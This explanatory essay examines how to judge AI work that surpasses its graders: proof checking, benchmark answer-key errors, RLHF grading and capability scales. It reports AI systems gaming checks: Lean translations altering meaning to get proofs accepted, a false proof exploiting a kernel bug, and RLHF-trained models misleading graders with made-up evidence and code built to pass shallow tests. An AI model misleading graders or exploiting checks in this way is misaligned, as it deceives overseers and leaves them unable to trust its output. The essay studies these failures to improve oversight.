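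That slip would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse, such as adding a condition that no numbers meet. The permanent shows how much the details matter. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Anyone reading a formal version of VP ≠ VNP therefore has to check which number systems it covers.

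In most of the mismatches in the published files, Lean has confirmed a true statement that is weaker than the paper's. The Lean theorem in OpenAI's refutation of ETH gives a slightly slower running time than the paper does. Szeider read the theorem and found that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic keeps its formal statement in a short file so that people can read it. But of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result, and notes that OpenAI never said the code did.

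How much work this leaves for people depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which also has an AI-written formal proof, requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change its meaning to get it accepted. The paper says this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn from the written argument, but it matters less if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal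 statement is right.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report. An old version of an independent checker had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The proof needed a separate flaw in each checker to pass both, so using several checkers helps, but strong AI systems may be unusually good at finding such flaws.

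The check is still very useful. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code.

When Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked that nobody could check 250,000 pages. In *When science communicators spread misinformation* (2026), sunshowers replied that formal systems exist to separate whether a proof is valid from whether anyone understands it. Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and doesn't know they are true until he has studied them. Friedman wants to understand a proof himself, but a judge who only has to grade it can manage without understanding it, just as Goldman's novice can rely on an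 astronomer with a good record.

People may also come to understand a result later. Within days of the refutation of ETH, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another.

### Letting the systems compete

Nobody has to judge the moves to rank chess players, because the rules settle who wins. The Elo system turns the results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

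E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a 400-point lead, this is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) = 10/11, or about 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, the 400-point favourite gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

This is the same curve that a reward model uses in RLHF, but in different units and with game results instead of people's preferences.

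Chess engines far stronger than any human can be ranked by playing them against each other. Suppose one engine is rated 1,000 points above the world's best player and another is rated 1,200 points above. They would score 99.7% and 99.9% against that player, so telling them apart would take thousands of games. If they played each other, the stronger engine would score 76%, and a few dozen games would show which one it was.

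Elo ratings measure players only relative to each other, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. They also do not show how far the best engine is from perfect play, and a single number cannot describe players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers have used Elo ratings to measure how far AI systems outmatch their overseers, but the ratings work best where the outcome cannot be disputed.

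### Catching contradictions

Even without contests or an answer key, a judge can notice when a system contradicts itself. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass by June and a 60% chance that it will pass by December of the same year. Any law that passes by June has also passed by December, so the first probability should not be higher than the second. A judge who knows nothing about the law can therefore tell that at least one of the model's numbers is off by five points or more.

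In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried this approach on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, and found contradictions in all three. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

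The chess result is the most telling because an engine can play better than any human and still make an error that a beginner can spot. The legal case relies on a human rule that a longer criminal record should not lead to more lenient treatment. Most people would agree with that rule, but a consistency check is unreliable if the rule behind it is wrong.

A system that passes every consistency check may still be wrong. A chess program that rates every position as even will always give equivalent boards the same rating, even though many of those ratings are wrong. Someone who reasons carefully from a false theory can also be consistent. Consistency checks can therefore show that a system makes errors of at least a certain size, but not that its errors are small.

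Consistency may still be useful evidence in practice. Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues later scored AI forecasters by how much a trader could earn from the contradictions in their predictions. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. That link could weaken if developers trained models to pass consistency checks, since making two answers agree is easier than making both right.

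### Proofs, code and plans

A formal proof is the easiest of the three outputs to judge. The judge has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, then run one or two up-to-date proof checkers. Running them can need a powerful computer. Xena reports that a check of the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem kept running out of memory until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

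Some parts of a large code base have an exact specification. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items in the right order, and a developer can prove in Lean that it always does. Developers can also time two versions of a program to see which is faster, or check that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. But nobody has an exact specification of everything users want from a large program, or of every way an attacker might misuse it. Random tests are also poor at finding a bug that shows up on one input in a billion, just as they are poor at finding one conflict in a long schedule.

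A reviewer can check very little of a research plan. No one can state "this is worth five years of work" as a theorem, or settle which of two plans is better by having them play a game. The reviewer can verify the arithmetic and look for contradictions, but if the plan passes, she has to rely on her own opinion of whether the idea is any good.

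## How reliable are human graders on work they could not do themselves?

A reviewer can misjudge a research plan, or any other work that can't be checked mechanically, because she has too little time, because she knows too little, or because the system that produced the work has learned what wins her approval. Extra time does little for a reviewer who lacks the knowledge, and an expert in a hurry can miss mistakes she would normally catch. Many grading errors have more than one of these causes.

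### Mistakes in the answer key

Most benchmarks score answers against a stored key, so the people who write and check the key are in effect the graders.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions from over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected them from nearly 1,000 experts (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes and considered a question only if several leading AI models had failed it. People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions, but they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

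In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%.

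The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, then ran their own review and found expert disagreement of about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across the whole exam. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. FutureHouse's figure may be somewhat high, since a published paper can be wrong too, but even 15% is larger than most of the gaps between leading models' scores.

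The physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One of these, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses one million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is perfect.

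Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. A system that answers everything correctly scores 90%. To score 95%, a system has to give the key's wrong answer at least five times, either because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it or because it saw the key in training. Above 90%, a higher score means matching more of the key's errors. As with a fallible judge, the errors also narrow the gaps between systems' scores.

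HLE removed questions that models answered correctly, which probably raised its share of errors. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and that the models solve 80% of the sound questions but match a wrong key only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 of the 950 sound questions would remain, along with about 48 of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 20%. Better models would raise it further, because they would remove more of the sound questions.

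In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with teams of experts at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on text questions where they had changed the question or its answer.

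One of the errors concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both jobs, it should in theory accept everything. The answer key's author wrote that it would accept slightly less, mistaking a quirk of computer hardware for a property of the method.

Across all the text questions, the seven models in the published results gained roughly 8 to 12 points, and none overtook another. The original exam had understated what the models could do but ranked them correctly. On the corrected questions alone, though, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The gains may be somewhat too large, because the reviewers used AI models' answers to help decide which questions looked suspicious. This made the reviewers more likely to catch errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

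### Errors that AI systems found

FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after people checked the results. These 147 problems made up about 42% of the benchmark.

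Grading errors on such a difficult test lower the strongest models' scores most. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault in Epoch's grading that had affected scores on a research-level problem. When Epoch re-graded the old solutions, the only correct ones came from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Weaker models' scores were unaffected because they had not solved the problem.

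Even easy tests can contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how researchers rechecked three statistics exams, looking at every multiple-choice question on which at most one AI model had matched the answer key. In a high-school exam, two of the 25 keyed answers were wrong. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Anyone qualified to write the exam would know the right order, so this was probably a slip that a second look would have caught. The researchers found no errors in the other two exams, one of them at doctoral level, but their method only catches errors when the models disagree with the key, so it would miss a mistake that the models share with the exam's author.

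### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks usually replace the answer key with automatic tests, but people have to write those too. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

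OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that required details the task never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

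Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The best published score had stalled at 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures. Models also passed some tests that they had no fair way to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model passed by using its memory of the project's history, noting in its written reasoning that the real software had added this parameter in a later version.

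OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each. The engineers judged 249 broken, while AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken. The engineers named lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

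OpenAI has a motive to blame the tests when its models fail. The earlier audit also covered only problems that were hard for a model, so it was likely to find overly strict tests and unlikely to find lax ones. The later audit is more balanced and also casts doubt on successes. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

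### Training on human approval

RLHF adjusts a system to win its graders' approval, whereas mistakes in an answer key are not a response to any particular system. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

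Human graders then judged the models' answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems, without knowing whether each answer was produced before or after RLHF. For the questions, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to choose between two possible answers, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Graders earned more money for correct judgements.

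The researchers ran the question experiment twice. In one version the reward came from a model of how people had judged similar arguments without a time limit. In the other it came from a model of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies to a prompt. In all three experiments, the graders' verdicts changed even though the number of correct answers barely did.

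| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Grading errors, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only the cases where both versions of the model were wrong, so the rise is not due to a change in which questions each version got wrong.

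The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. Adding more graders would not help. If three graders each had a 41.5% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right only about 37% of the time.

After RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more plausible made-up evidence, such as statistics. The programming model's code became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that graders tended to write. One incorrect program passed every test its grader tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

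The programming result is partly a product of the set-up. The researchers had too little data to reward actual human approval, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because it tracked people's verdicts well, but a model trained on it will learn to pass simple tests. The objection doesn't apply to the question experiments, where the rewards came from human judgements and the graders were misled at least as badly.

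Lack of time explains much of the original error rate. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. But the time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it cannot explain the increase in errors on its own. The graders did not make less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

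They did not vary the graders' skill or time, so their results do not show how much an extra hour would have helped. Their models are also tiny by current standards. A newer model might mislead graders less often because it is right more often, or its wrong answers might be more convincing. The lax tests in SWE-Bench Pro show that the same weakness occurs in professional work. Using such tests as a training reward would reinforce incomplete fixes.

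### What the crowd prefers

Chatbot Arena also uses its votes to rank models with chess-style Elo ratings, which companies use to evaluate and advertise their products. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are anonymous and untrained, and may spend only about a minute on a comparison. They also cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In another case they cite, a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer but worse replies.

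A modest preference for style can move a model a long way up a ranking. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but voters choose one of them 60% of the time because its answers are longer and more confident. That gives it an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of this lead more precise but would not remove it.

This bias does not cancel out in the ranking, because a developer can train one of the two models to suit the voters. The votes are still good evidence about what people like. The person who typed a casual request is well placed to judge whether the chatbot understood it and replied in a pleasant tone, but she is much less well placed to judge whether an answer is correct if she asked because she didn't know it.

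### Agreement between graders

Agreement between experts is an imperfect measure of how reliable their grades are, though people often rely on it. If two graders each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At 90% accuracy they disagree 18% of the time, so the level of disagreement HLE's organisers found in biology, chemistry and health is compatible with fairly good graders. But graders who share a misconception will agree while both are wrong.

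In the programming experiment, different graders' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the programs actually worked. If correctness had been the only thing linking the verdicts, the correlation between graders would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Something else must also have linked them, and a likely candidate is the graders' habit of writing the same sort of simple tests. Another grader with the same habit would add little evidence about whether a program works, just as another person who defers to the same teacher adds little in Goldman's example.

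Specialists with more time can do better. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems written by leading experts, and OpenAI published attempts at all ten in February 2026. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. The experts found an error in one proof that OpenAI had been confident about. Several others were still under review, so even the experts could not judge all ten quickly.

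### Which remedy fits which error

Giving reviewers more time costs more money. Three reviewers would need 7,500 hours to spend an hour each on every one of HLE's 2,500 questions, compared with 625 hours at five minutes each. The longer review would probably catch many slips and careless answer keys, but three independent experts per problem missed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers who later found those faults were more numerous, and OpenAI knew where to look from a strong model's earlier failures. Checking a test again after models have taken it is therefore often a better use of reviewers' time than checking it for longer beforehand.

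When nobody on the panel knows the answer to a question, settling it takes a specialist or new evidence. Of the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass at first, 37% had definitely wrong answers. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. Part of that difference comes from their caution, since they chose not to repair questions in fields where correctness is hard to establish. They labelled each unsettled question with the kind of specialist needed. Even specialists may not know the answers to some questions until someone does the experiment.

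Better reviewing alone is less likely to fix outputs shaped to please the grader, because training on the new reviewers' approval rewards the model for exploiting their weaknesses too. Reviewers can use checks that played no part in training, such as tests with unusual inputs, as long as the developer doesn't later use them as a reward. The developer can also reward correct answers instead of approved ones, which worked for Wen and colleagues. But this requires someone to know the correct answers, in which case the developer has little need for human approval.

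## What do capability scores mean once systems pass the people who set the scale?

Even with a perfect answer key and perfect grading, a test can't distinguish between systems that all get nearly everything right. A times-table quiz can be used to compare eight-year-olds, but not to find out which of two mathematics professors is better. AI systems have outgrown many of their tests in this way, and harder tests are difficult to make because people usually judge difficulty by their own abilities.

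### Where the information goes

Item response theory, the method from human testing that allows for the difficulty of each question, shows how quickly an easy test loses its value. In the two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, it rises to 73% for a test-taker one unit above the question's difficulty and to 98% for one four units above.

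The information that a single answer gives about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information about a system's ability when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. With a discrimination of 1, a question at the system's own level provides 0.25 units of information, while a question four units below that level provides about 0.018, roughly one-fourteenth as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions at the system's level give a standard error of 0.2 units, and a hundred that are four units too easy give 0.75. An evaluator would need about 1,400 of the easy questions to match the precision of the first test.

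Suppose one system is one unit better than another. On a test at the weaker system's level, they score 50% and 73%. On a test four units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference of about one question in a hundred. Someone who saw only the scores on the easier test might think progress had nearly stopped. In practice, scores often level off sooner, because errors in the answer key keep even a flawless system below 100%.

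A perfect score is worse still, because a higher θ always fits it slightly better and so the formula has no best estimate. The evaluator learns only that the system is probably above a certain level, not how far above.

Harder questions can extend a capability scale past human performance, even if people can't answer them. An evaluator can work out a question's difficulty from which AI systems get it right, as long as there is some way to check the answers. But the resulting scores don't clearly show what a system could do at work.

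### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizon gives the numbers a meaning by using human working time to measure how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has four main steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
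2. The AI system attempts each task six times, using tools and supporting software that METR has first adjusted on a separate, smaller set of tasks. A program scores the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, p, from the human time, t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%.

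The curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α is higher for more able systems and β is how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as item response theory anchored to an outside scale, with human time taking the place of an abstract difficulty.

At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.8, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The same system's 80% horizon is 52 minutes. Both figures describe the same results, so someone reading a headline that leaves out the success rate could misjudge the horizon by a factor of about five.

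A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

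The human times are less reliable than they appear. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For tasks that people did attempt, METR averages only the successful attempts, so if half the people failed, the average reflects only the half who were able to finish.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) carried these uncertainties through to the final figures. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the best systems' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation.

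An error that doubles the human time for every task also doubles every system's horizon and leaves the rate of growth unchanged. An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would distort the measured rate. For example, if METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks are too short and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

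Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems, and their findings are another reason for caution. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Above 16 hours

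In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. On the new set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

Changing the tasks also changed the results for older systems. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the one for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the trend partly reflects which tasks METR chose.

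By May the larger set was nearly too easy to measure the best systems too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than nearly all the tasks in the set. METR can still estimate that length by extending the curve, but the estimate then depends largely on results from much shorter tasks.

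Near the ceiling, a system's time horizon can fall because the system did better, which should not happen with any sensible measure of ability. The researcher Gregory Lewis gives an example in *General capability* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it had failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% success at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter one.

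Ordinary analysis choices also matter more there. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent systems' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20% and affected earlier systems less.

### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR responded in November by adding harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is around 110 days, between the two doubling times METR had reported in January (131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for systems since 2024). The update is therefore good evidence that rapid growth has continued, but weak evidence that it has accelerated further.

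The new tasks raise the test's ceiling but make its unit, the time a human needs, less certain. Newsroom America describes them as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. When METR has no reliable timing, it normally uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task. An expert who says a problem would take a week, without having worked on it for that long, is guessing. If such guesses are 50% too high for the longest tasks, a horizon of 27 hours is really 18, though the ranking of the systems would probably stay the same.

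METR's unit, human time, cannot measure work that nobody has managed to do. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. The question has no useful answer, because most physicists would never have discovered it. An AI system that solved a comparable problem today would deserve a very high score, but we could not use human time to work out how high. If the answer could be checked, we would still know that the system had succeeded.

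On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, but they do worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended work.

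The philosophy result is harder to interpret than a failed programming task, because it can only be checked against the opinions of people who are good at judging arguments. A model that disagrees with them may have worse judgement or, less plausibly for now, better judgement, just as a model that disagrees with human readers may have found a cancer they missed. The second explanation will become more plausible as models improve.

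### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI deals with ceilings by joining tests together. If a system has outgrown one test, its results on a harder test can place it on the same scale, provided that some systems have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model the score of system m on benchmark b as

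score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. This is the formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and system A scores 88% on the older one and 50% on the newer one. A's capability is then two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. If system B is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, it is one unit more capable than A, which puts it three units above the old benchmark's difficulty.

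Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have been poorly connected to the rest.

As with Elo ratings, the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old and now very easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. Epoch's public index later put the same model at 150 because it uses a different zero and unit.

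The index agrees fairly well with METR's results. A straight-line fit between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark. This suggests that both methods detect something real that makes some systems better than others at many tasks.

A single number also hides differences in how well a model does on different tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A company choosing a model for either kind of task should look at the relevant benchmark rather than the index.

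The index is also least certain at the frontier. Nearly every model scores close to zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks. The curve is almost flat there, as it is near the ceiling, so a large difference in ability produces a tiny difference in scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

### Order without distances

AI progress looks fairly steady on Epoch's index but rises steeply on METR's chart of hours. Lewis argues that the two show much the same thing on different vertical axes, and that neither can show how fast AI is actually improving. A higher score is decent evidence that one system is better than another, but it doesn't establish how much better, because equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability.

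Physics gives a reason to treat the increase from 10°C to 20°C as equal to the increase from 20°C to 30°C, and the two remain equal in Fahrenheit. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so the size of each step on the index depends on the curve the researchers chose.

That choice puts 73% one unit above 50% and one unit below 88%. Another curve would space these scores differently, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, which fit almost the same, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. He accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture.

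Lewis worries more that people keep writing new benchmarks for the latest systems. Around 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. If people start testing systems on skills those systems have just gained, progress can seem to speed up even if overall ability keeps growing at the same rate.

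METR's chart shows a similar acceleration in 2024, but Lewis suggests that it could have a similar cause, so it may not be independent confirmation. METR's tasks include a set of very short actions and a set of much longer projects, and the trend steepens at about the point where the best systems move from the first set to the second. The longer projects separate systems more sharply because they require many steps to go right in a row. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole project has a 35% chance, and raising each step to 95% raises the project to 60%.

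Both accounts can explain why Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their recent training on that sort of task. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so his account also predicts no jump there. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, which seems right, since a real acceleration would leave much the same pattern.

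Time horizons have a real unit, the hour, and a real zero, but capability is probably not proportional to them. Lewis considers what would follow if it were. In the data he used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. The step between these neighbouring versions would then be larger than all the progress from the invention of computers up to Opus 4.5, which few people who used both models would accept.

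His explanation is that human completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, needs several minutes for a tricky algebra problem, and might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student finds routine. That difference in time doesn't mean the student is thousands of times cleverer. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the human time, then steady gains in ability will make the horizon double at a steady rate. On METR's older tasks, each gain of six percentage points in the raw score corresponded to about one doubling.

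The objection is strongest against people who use these charts to argue that AI capability itself is growing exponentially or has hit a wall. It matters much less to an employer who just wants to know whether the system can do a week-long project. Doubling the length of a feasible task is useful whether or not the system has become "twice as capable". Lewis himself suggests that economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, may be the least bad summary. One advantage of these measures is that readers already know what money means.

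### Twenty-seven hours or twelve minutes

AI companies have begun to publish how well their systems do on their own researchers' work, and the results look much less impressive than METR's. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it published a second report with the same title and the subtitle *The jagged frontier*.

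*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The September announcement and the November figures are compatible, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail on half of those that take an afternoon.

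Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though Google's systems were automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

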